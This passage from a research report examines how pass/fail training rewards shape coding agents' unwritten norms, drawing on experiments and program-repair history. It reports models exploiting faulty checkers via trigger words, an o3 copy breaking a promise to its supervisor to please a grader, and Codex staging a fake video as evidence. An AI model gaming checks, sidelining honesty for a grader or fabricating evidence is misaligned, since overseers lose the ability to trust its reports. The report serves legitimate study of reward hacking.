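A developer who wants small edits could train the model on examples instead of using a reward. Zhu and colleagues tried three ways. In plain fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the known minimal repairs. In a gentler version, it wrote eight repairs per program and learned from the three smallest that passed. In preference training, it learned to favour its own smallest passing repair over its largest. The last column of the table gives the change in percentage points on LiveCodeBench, a general programming benchmark on which the model scored 32.6 percent before this training.

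| Training | Pass rate, familiar damage | Pass rate, new damage | Excess, new damage | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on minimal repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 |
| Fine-tuning on own small repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with edit penalty | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 |

After plain fine-tuning, the model repaired nearly all damage of familiar kinds but did very badly on new kinds. Its average excess of about zero is misleading because the average covers only repairs that pass, and more than half failed. The model had apparently learned to undo particular kinds of damage. Fine-tuning also cut its general programming score nearly in half.

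The other methods used the model's own repairs, and all three still worked on new damage. Reinforcement learning made the smallest edits of the three and was the only method that did not reduce the general score. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that training on a model's own fresh outputs changes it less than training on outside examples. The choice of reward mattered a great deal in this experiment, but once the reward included the norm, reinforcement learning was the best way to teach it. This complicates the common worry that reinforcement learning is the stage that damages norms.

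### Weak and strengthened test suites

Researchers can also vary how many plain errors the tests let through, to check whether training favours the errors they miss. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, did this with 250 short Python tasks. He rewarded some copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B using the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and others using about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Training was otherwise the same, with five runs of 400 steps for each reward and no KL penalty. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons before collecting the data.

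The weak tests inflated the score during training by 8.4 percentage points but made little difference to the model's ability. On tasks outside the training set, the copies trained with the strengthened tests scored 0.2 points higher. The upper confidence limit on that difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss.

Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones earned full reward, as do passing patches that break a norm. If training had favoured these programs, their share of the rewarded programs would have grown. It went from 14.5 percent in the first quarter of training to 15.2 percent in the last, a change well within the noise. With two other small models, the share stayed flat for Llama-3.2-1B and fell slightly for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. Runs of 800 steps with these two models also found no growth, although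 the Llama experiment would probably not have detected a rise of four percentage points.

Zhang audited all 2,821 such programs from the Qwen runs and judged only 48 percent to be faulty. The interval is wide, from 36 to 61 percent, because the faults cluster in a few tasks. In other cases, the extra tests rejected correct code or used inputs that the task did not allow.

The untrained model already made these mistakes. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from it and measured what share of the passing ones failed the extra tests. Tasks with a higher share also tended to have more wrongly rewarded programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. For nine of 11 errors that kept recurring during training, the untrained models' accepted but faulty programs gave the typical wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did. The formula for the penalized optimum predicts this pattern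 for outputs that earn the same reward.

The result supports the inheritance claim, since the model kept its mistakes. It is weaker evidence about long training than it looks, because both sets of copies improved by only two to three points on held-out tasks from the same benchmark. In the simple drift calculation, the mix of passing outputs shifts only as the pass rate rises, so such a small improvement would cause little drift.

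### When a faulty check takes over

In the arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, rewarding one word made accuracy collapse, which seems to contradict Zhang's experiment. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with several kinds of faulty checker, and the outcome depended on the kind of error the checker made. Both models started at about 20 percent correct and could reach about 90 percent with a perfect checker.

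| Error in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flips some verdicts at random | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Rejects every answer written in English | Much slower progress |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Stuck at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stuck at a lower level |
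| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse to nearly zero |

When the checker wrongly rejected answers, the models learned to avoid the rejections. For example, when it rejected answers in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated words that made the language detector misidentify the language. When the checker accepted near misses, nearly every wrong answer was passing by about training step 50. All attempts then earned the same reward, so the models had nothing left to learn from.

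The checker's overall error rate did not predict how much it harmed training. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses by allowing them only above or only below the correct answer. The checker then made fewer errors at the start, but training ended worse, probably because the one-sided range pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

To explain why one word led to a plateau and another to collapse, they measured how each went together with correct work. The conditional advantage of a feature is

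C = average of (correctness − group mean) / group standard deviation, over all outputs with the feature.

Suppose a model attempts a sum four times and gets two right. Each correct attempt has a value of +1 and each wrong one has a value of −1. C is +1 if the feature appears only in the two correct attempts, −1 if it appears only in the two wrong ones, and 0 if it appears in one of each. Rewarding a common feature tended to cause collapse when C was negative and caused a plateau when C was positive. Rare features with a negative C mostly faded before they could do harm.

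These results fit with Zhang's because the errors in the two experiments differ in how much they help a model pass. In the arithmetic experiment, one word made any answer pass, so at the start of training it raised the chance of reward from about 20 to 100 percent on every task. In Zhang's experiment, a wrong program earned no more than a correct one and passed only on its own task, so the model had no single trick to learn.

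A catch-all error handler falls between these cases. Like the word "Certainly", it is a single habit that a model can use on many tasks, but its advantage is probably a few points rather than 80. In the replicator model described earlier, an 80-point advantage spreads a habit 16 times as fast as a 5-point one. Such a habit could therefore spread during long training but go undetected in an experiment of a few hundred steps.

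Egashira and colleagues also used the perfect checker on only some of the steps. Using it on one step in ten removed most of the damage in the plateau cases, but preventing collapse required using it on one step in two. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct work. A developer could similarly add an expensive check, such as a reviewer's verdict, to a fraction of the training steps, but by analogy this would remove a bad habit only if the reviewer marked it down.

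### From small models to a frontier run

The models in these experiments have 1 to 14 billion parameters, and they wrote short programs or did arithmetic. The experiments can show that a mechanism exists because the researchers vary only the reward. They are a poor guide to how strong the effect is in a frontier agent, which trains for much longer and works through many steps on a repository.

It isn't clear which way the error would go. A more capable model can better predict which of its patches will pass, and in the earlier calculation this ability keeps a slightly useful habit from spreading to tasks where it doesn't help. But longer training gives a small advantage more time to add up, and Zhang cites evidence that the pressure to exploit a reward grows with task length. A capable model may also learn something about the grader, which a small model trained on short tasks probably won't.

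Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied copies of o3 from a real frontier training run that did not include safety training. Later copies more strongly followed the coding style that the grader supposedly preferred, though how much this shows depends on the experiment's design.

The researchers fine-tuned each copy of the model on invented documents because a capable model may disbelieve a preference stated in the prompt, or recognise that it is being tested. The documents described which style people or graders preferred but never how AI models behaved, so the model had no example to imitate.

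Another problem is that a model may conclude that users want whatever the grader rewards, and adopt the style for the users' sake. To separate the motives, each version learned about two opposed preferences. In one version, for example, the grader likes defensive error handling and users dislike it, and in the other the preferences are swapped. If R is the share of programs with the style, the measured effect is

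gap = logit(R when the grader likes it) − logit(R when the users like it), where logit(R) = log( R / (1 − R) ).

The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which of the three each copy had been trained to please.

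In the o3 run, the growth of this gap varied across the 14 coding evaluations. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. This comparison is a useful control because greater suggestibility alone would have widened the gap everywhere.

The effect was larger in a test of honesty, where the model could keep a promise to its supervisor only by leaving a task unfinished. A late copy of the model broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9 percent of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. An early copy broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. By the formula above, the gap is about 4.2 for the late copy and 0.7 for the early one.

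This experiment compares points in one training run, not different rewards, so it can't show which part of the reward caused the change. A result from Højmark and colleagues comes closer to doing so. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

The finding raises a possibility about unwritten norms that neither the inheritance claim nor the erosion claim covers. An agent might write small patches because it expects the grader to reward them. It would then appear to keep the norm, but would drop it where it believed that only the tests counted. Højmark and colleagues did not test edit size, and programmers share no norm on two of the three style choices they did test, quotation marks and loops, but their method would work for edit size with little change.

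### Rewards that score quality

The natural remedy for a reward that ignores quality is to score quality as well. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving model-written code, including training with such rewards, and found that models often exploit a single automatic score. Some fixes satisfied a static analyzer (a program that flags suspicious code without running it) but not human reviewers. Some models trained by reinforcement learning wrote trivial code, which gives an analyzer almost nothing to flag.

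The studies often can't reveal such failures, because only 70 of the 628 measured any aspect of quality besides the one they aimed to improve. Nearly three in ten of the reported improvements came without a correctness result, and in about another quarter correctness was unchanged, mixed or lower.

Kadam therefore reran ten techniques on four models. As a baseline, he had each model write several programs and kept the one with the best score, which included the analyzer's verdict. When every technique could make the same number of model calls, training and repeated rounds of analyzer feedback beat this baseline only on the number of issues that their own analyzers reported. Another language model, acting as a judge, rated the code from the feedback rounds lower for all four models. So a falling issue count is poor evidence that the code has improved by any other standard.

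Replacing the analyzer with human or model judgments introduces other biases. Kadam cites research in which higher scores from learned reward models came largely from longer answers, and other work that found a bias towards longer outputs in GRPO itself, even with pass/fail rewards. If either effect carries over to code, training could make patches longer for reasons unrelated to the tests. This is a guess, because the research concerned answers in general.

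Zhu and colleagues' edit penalty avoided the worst of these problems, partly because the reward still included the tests. Without them, the formula would give an unchanged program the highest score. With a reward that the researchers call edit-only, the model still repaired 77.5 percent of the programs. Presumably that version still deducted 0.2 for failed repairs, since otherwise the model should have learned to leave programs unchanged. This agrees with Kadam's observation that analyzer-driven techniques preserved correctness mainly when they also required the code to pass tests or a similar check.

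The edit penalty also reduced added cognitive complexity, which it did not score, to 0.185, compared with 0.677 after training on correctness alone. But when Zhu and colleagues put complexity into the reward alongside edit distance, the model's repairs had an added complexity of 0.769 and an excess of 0.151, both far worse than with the edit penalty alone. They suspect that complexity is too coarse a measure for small repairs, because most one-token changes don't affect it.

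## Why human programmers keep norms that no test enforces

A developer can add edit size to a reward because there is a formula for it. Most tacit norms have no formula, yet human programmers keep them much of the time, even when a worse patch would pass the tests. One way to find out why is to compare people with earlier repair programs, which language models have since made obsolete. Those programs worked from the same kind of tests but had little or no information about how people write code.

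### Search with only the tests to go by

*GenProg* (2012), by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a system that repairs C programs by imitating biological evolution. The system needs one test that exposes the bug and several that the program already passes.

1. Run the tests and record which statements each one executes. GenProg changes only statements that the failing test reaches, and favours those that no other test reaches.
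2. Create 40 variants of the program by deleting statements, swapping them, or inserting copies of statements from elsewhere in the program. GenProg never writes new code.
3. Run the tests on each variant. Passing the test that exposes the bug earns 10 points, and passing any other test earns 1.
4. Discard the weaker variants, recombine and change the rest, and test again, for up to 10 generations.
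5. When a variant passes every test, remove all the changes it can lose without failing one.

The last step, a clean-up, was needed because the search itself did not tend to keep changes small. A variant that passed typically contained at least ten times as many changes as the repair needed. After the clean-up, the patches for 16 programs averaged 5.1 lines. Le Goues and colleagues had to add the norm of small changes by hand, and they could do so because changes are easy to count.

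Later work counted a bug as fixed if GenProg's patch passed the tests, and reported that GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs in a larger benchmark. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues examined the patches themselves, along with patches from two related systems, AE and RSRepair. RSRepair searches at random.

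| System | Patches examined | Pass the tests | Correct | Passing patches that amount to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

Most of the patches examined appeared to pass only because the scripts that ran the tests were faulty. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 scripts checked only that the program ended without an error code, not the image it produced.

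Nearly all the patches that did pass had the effect of deleting one piece of code or of exiting a function or the program early. In a common pattern, one test triggers a bug in a feature that no other test uses, so removing the feature makes the failure go away. In one program, a check against buffer overflows (writing past the end of a block of memory) was too strict, and the patch removed the check and let the overflows happen.

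Deleting code is sometimes the right fix. Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali that only deletes code, and it found patches that passed the tests for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for three. GenProg found passing patches for 18 and correct ones for two. In their retrospective *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) consider many of GenProg's design decisions less important than its proof that a machine could generate useful patches at all.

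GenProg hardly optimized for the tests at all, so these deletions were not the result of hard optimization. In the 2012 experiments, it tried at most about 800 candidates per trial, with 40 variants in each of 10 generations and no more than two runs. Most bugs in the larger benchmark also had just one failing test, so a variant either passed that test or scored no better than the original program. Qi and colleagues point out that evolution can easily become random search under these conditions.

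Better tests did not help either. When Qi and colleagues reran GenProg with stronger tests, it found new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added tests to catch those patches, it found none. GenProg may rarely have been able to produce a correct patch. A later system could express correct patches for 20 of the bugs, and GenProg could express only three of those patches.

### Search in an order learned from people

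That later system, SPR, makes small edits such as adding a condition to an "if" statement, and tries them in an order set by hand-written rules. Long and Rinard, in *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code* (2016), kept its edits but learned the order from people. Their system, Prophet, gives each candidate patch a probability of being correct:

p(patch) ∝ (1 − c)^k · exp(w · f).

Here k is the changed statement's position in a list ordered from most to least suspicious, and c is a constant. The list f records yes-or-no features of the patch, such as whether it puts a condition in front of a function call. Prophet sets the weights w to make 777 human bug fixes from eight open-source projects as probable as possible. It then tests candidates in order of probability. When Long and Rinard tested Prophet on a project, they left that project's fixes out of the training data.

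A bug in the PHP interpreter shows how learning from human fixes can help Prophet rank patches. PHP's function for checking whether a value exists wrongly printed an error when given a position beyond the end of a string. The correct patch puts a condition in front of the statement that prints the error. Another patch returns from the function at that point, before the function has set its result. It passes all 6,957 tests because the test that exposes the bug doesn't check the result. Prophet ranks it below the correct patch because its learned weights penalize a return placed before a later assignment.

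Long and Rinard compared several orders on the same candidates for 69 bugs. The candidates included a correct patch for 19 of them.

| Order of candidates | Bugs whose first passing patch is correct | Average position of the correct patch |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7 | top 41.8% |
| Most suspicious statement first | 8 | top 20.7% |
| Hand-written rules (SPR) | 11 | top 17.5% |
| Learned from human fixes (Prophet) | 15 | top 11.5% |

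GenProg found a correct patch for one of the 69 bugs. The increase from one to seven with the random order seems to come mostly from better candidates, though the search method also differs. The further increase to 15 comes from the learned order alone, but its size is uncertain because the random order was run only once. For five of the 19 bugs, the order did not affect correctness because every passing patch that Prophet found was correct.

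The preference learned from people also had a drawback. One benchmark task was to end support for two-digit years, and the correct patch only deletes the code that provides it. Kali, GenProg and AE all found this patch, but Prophet ranked it low because few human fixes only remove code.

Prophet learned from human examples, yet its first passing patch was wrong for 24 of the 39 bugs where it found one. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, counted the patches that such systems have to choose from. Wrong patches that passed the tests typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, and sometimes by a thousand to one. For PHP, whose test suite is at least ten times as large as any other in the benchmark, the ratio was usually in the tens.

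They also enlarged the set of candidate patches in various ways. Larger sets contained correct patches for more bugs, but the systems often found correct patches for fewer, because testing took longer and more wrong patches could pass the tests first. A wider search can therefore give worse results if tests are the only check on the patches.

### What restrains a person

A human programmer could also delete a feature to make a failing test pass. Qi and colleagues think test suites that are too weak for a repair system may be adequate for people, who understand the application and are motivated to produce correct patches. An agent may have that understanding without the motivation, or the motivation without the understanding.

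*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985), the classic account of what programmers understand about their programs, argues that this understanding is the main product of programming. Naur calls it the programmers' theory of the program. In his first case, one group had written a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on another computer. The second group had the annotated code, full documentation and much written discussion of the design. Yet several of its major proposals made no use of facilities the compiler already had and added patches that would have destroyed its simplicity. The original group saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives.

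Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's advice. After about ten years the old structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless.

According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can explain how it corresponds to the world, justify each part of it, and see which existing facility a new request resembles. He held that nobody can reduce these resemblances to rules. Several changes may be "all correct" in behaviour while only some fit the theory, and he thought only people who have the theory can tell which ones do. Many of the norms this report calls tacit depend on such judgments.

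Naur's evidence is anecdotal, and some of it is second-hand. But in his compiler case, the second group was highly motivated and had no test score to maximize, and it still proposed changes that damaged the design. This counts somewhat against the view that people keep norms because nobody pushes them hard towards a score. A coding agent is in a similar position to the second group on each training task, except that it usually has nobody to ask.

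Other restraints come from the consequences of a bad patch for its author. The table sets them beside training with a pass/fail reward.

| Restraint | What it mainly discourages | Counterpart in pass/fail training |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the program | Changes that work against its design | What the agent reads during the task |
| Effort of writing | Long patches | A limit on tokens or steps, if there is one |
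| Reviewer's patience | Large or unclear changes | None |
| Having to maintain the result | Hidden errors, tangled structure | None, because the task ends with the patch |
| Reputation | Anything colleagues would remember | None |

Avoiding effort leads programmers to keep some norms and break others. Few people would type sixty unnecessary lines to fix a boundary error, so laziness helps keep changes small. But it also encourages people to leave an error handler empty or copy a function instead of sharing it, because both are less work. A language model can write sixty lines with little effort, so it lacks this reason to keep changes small.

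Maintenance and reputation matter to programmers because breaking a norm can have consequences for them later. A programmer who hides an error may have to trace the wrong data months afterward, or explain the error to the colleague who traced it. Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026), remarks that agents do things that would get a human fired immediately. In 2025 he asked OpenAI's Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. It produced a convincing video of the feature working before one change and failing after it. When Luu tried this by hand, he found that the agent had staged the video in an artificial browser environment. The agent had no career to lose, and although staging evidence is far worse than breaking a tacit norm, the case shows what concern for reputation normally prevents.

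The table describes only the pass/fail stage. Developers also use human or model raters, who can partly stand in for a reviewer. A company whose agents annoy customers also has a reputation to protect, and it can respond by changing the reward, as the experiment with an edit penalty did.

### How much each of them searches

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects for a measured score. It depends on how many candidates the process tries and how far it may move from its starting point.

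Human programmers try far fewer candidate fixes than automated systems do. A person might try three or four before the tests pass, though this is a guess, since published counts are hard to find. GenProg tried hundreds. Prophet sometimes went through thousands, and for one PHP bug the correct patch was the 10,742nd on its list. One pass through the training programs in the reinforcement learning experiment by Zhu and colleagues would produce about 66,000 repairs, and a frontier laboratory presumably generates many more.

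The number of candidates tried explains little by itself. Prophet tried more candidates than GenProg and did much better, because it tried them in a better order. It also matters whether success on one task changes how the process approaches the next one.

The catch-all handler in the earlier invented example starts in 10 percent of patches and passes slightly more often than the alternative. If a programmer keeps rewriting a patch until one version passes, the odds of ending up with the handler rise by a factor of 1.1, however many versions it takes. If the programmer's habits stay the same, the next bug starts again from 10 percent. But if a model is trained in each round to imitate the patches that passed, and then gets new tasks where it can't predict which patches will pass, the factor of 1.1 applies again every round. After 46 rounds, the handler appears in 90 percent of patches.

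People learn from success too, so their habits can also compound over a career. But they learn from far fewer tasks, and they also learn from reviewers, users and their own later regrets. Prophet's habits did not compound, because test results did not change the weights it had learned from human fixes.

### People under a single measure

One objection is that people also neglect what nobody measures once their pay depends on a single number. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a standard economic model of this, in which an employee divides effort among several tasks and the employer can measure the results of some tasks better than others.

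Suppose a programmer splits her day between getting tests to pass (x hours) and keeping the code easy to maintain (y hours). The employer can measure only x and pays a bonus of b for each hour's worth of it. With invented numbers,

her gain = fixed wage + b·x − (x + y − 8)²/2,

value to the employer = x·y.

Without a bonus (b = 0), she is happy to work eight hours, and she doesn't mind how she divides them because both kinds of work tire her equally. She can therefore follow a request for four hours of each, which gives the employer a value of 16. If b is 1, she works nine hours and spends them all on the tests, because maintenance earns her nothing, and the value falls to 0. A bonus of 0.1 has nearly the same effect, since she works 8.1 hours, all on the tests.

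The employer does best to pay no bonus, even though the measure of x is accurate and the worker responds strongly to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer this as one explanation of why firms so often pay fixed wages. It also suggests that programmers keep unmeasured norms partly because most employers don't pay them per passing test.

Suppose the other restraints, colleagues' respect and fewer emergencies, make each of her first four hours of maintenance work worth 0.5 to her. With a bonus of 0.1, she still does those four hours and spends 4.1 hours on the tests. With a bonus of 1, she does no maintenance. Restraints of this kind hold under a weak incentive but fail under a strong one. The only comparable restraint on a model trained on a pass/fail reward is a KL penalty, if there is one.

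As with an agent's limited steps or tokens, the trade-off exists only where the two kinds of work compete for the same hours.

Well-documented cases from software work with both a clear bonus and a clear loss of quality are hard to find. The history of GenProg, an automatic repair system, is a looser example. Researchers compared repair systems by the number of bugs for which each system found a patch that passed the tests. Qi and colleagues found several publications that analysed these patches but no systematic check of whether they were correct. In one study, developers worked with code that contained GenProg's patches. The study reported that they could maintain these patches as accurately as human-written ones and with less effort. Qi and colleagues saw no indication that any of the developers had noticed the patches were wrong.

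In this case, people focused on what was measured, but not because of a bonus. GenProg's developers had also inspected their early patches by hand and run them on extra inputs. Qi and colleagues mention another lapse closer to everyday work. Some automatic patches stopped a memory error by deleting the code that frees memory, which makes the program use more and more of it. They note that human developers often do the same when a memory bug is hard to fix.

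If people do drop norms under a strong single incentive, that supports the view that optimization pressure explains the behavior. The programmer in the example knows as much about maintainable code with the bonus as without it. The objection counts only against the idea that people keep norms because of something in human character that agents could never have.

### When people disagree about the norm

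Programmers also disagree about these norms, as the maintainers' 68 percent acceptance rate for human patches suggests. Some teams do well without practices that others think essential.

Luu spent the first decade of his career at Centaur, a small company that designed processors. It had no code review by default, no unit tests and almost no handwritten tests. Instead, about 1,000 machines constantly generated and ran new tests for some 20 designers and 20 test engineers. Luu says that the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year, and that its quality was higher than that of any software company he has worked for since.

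Luu's account of Centaur is one person's recollection of a hardware company that put about half its effort into testing. It suggests that a team can replace review with other ways of catching bugs. But review and unit tests are practices for enforcing expectations, not tacit norms themselves. Nothing in the account suggests that Centaur's designers approved of hidden errors or wasteful code.

Luu, a sceptic about ordinary practice, is comfortable shipping agents' code without human review. But he warns that when agents submit hundreds or thousands of changes a day, "everything that's not constrained from degrading will rapidly degrade". His remedy is to measure more of the qualities that currently go unmeasured.

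Programmers disagree about some borderline cases, such as whether to tidy a function while fixing it. In these cases there may be no human standard to measure an agent against, which limits what a comparison with people can show. There is much less disagreement that removing an overflow check or returning an invented discount is wrong.

### Pressure or knowledge

The contrast might suggest that agents differ from people in the optimization pressure they face rather than in what they know. The added clause shrank frontier models' edits, which is decent evidence that, for general norms, lack of knowledge is not the main problem. Zhu and colleagues found that the clause also worked on smaller open models, cutting their average excess edit distance from 0.176 to 0.121 and raising their pass rate from 78.8 to 82.8 percent.

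The claim is probably false for knowledge of a particular program. Naur's second group had every general norm expected of a professional, but it damaged the design because it lacked the theory of the program. An agent new to a repository could do the same even without any pressure from pass/fail training, because it would not know why the maintainers built a module the way they did.

GenProg doesn't support the claim either. It produced terrible patches under very little pressure because its search did not favor good ones from the start. Prophet's search did, and with the same tests and candidates, the first patch it found was correct about twice as often as when the candidates were tried in random order. The firmest result in this contrast is that when the tests leave many patches to choose from, the quality of the chosen patch depends heavily on what the search favors from the start.

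Prophet never trained on its own output, so the history of program repair can't show whether training on passing patches weakens those preferences. An experiment could test this by adjusting Prophet's weights after each round to favour the patches that had passed first. In the first round, Prophet would learn from 15 correct patches and 24 wrong ones.
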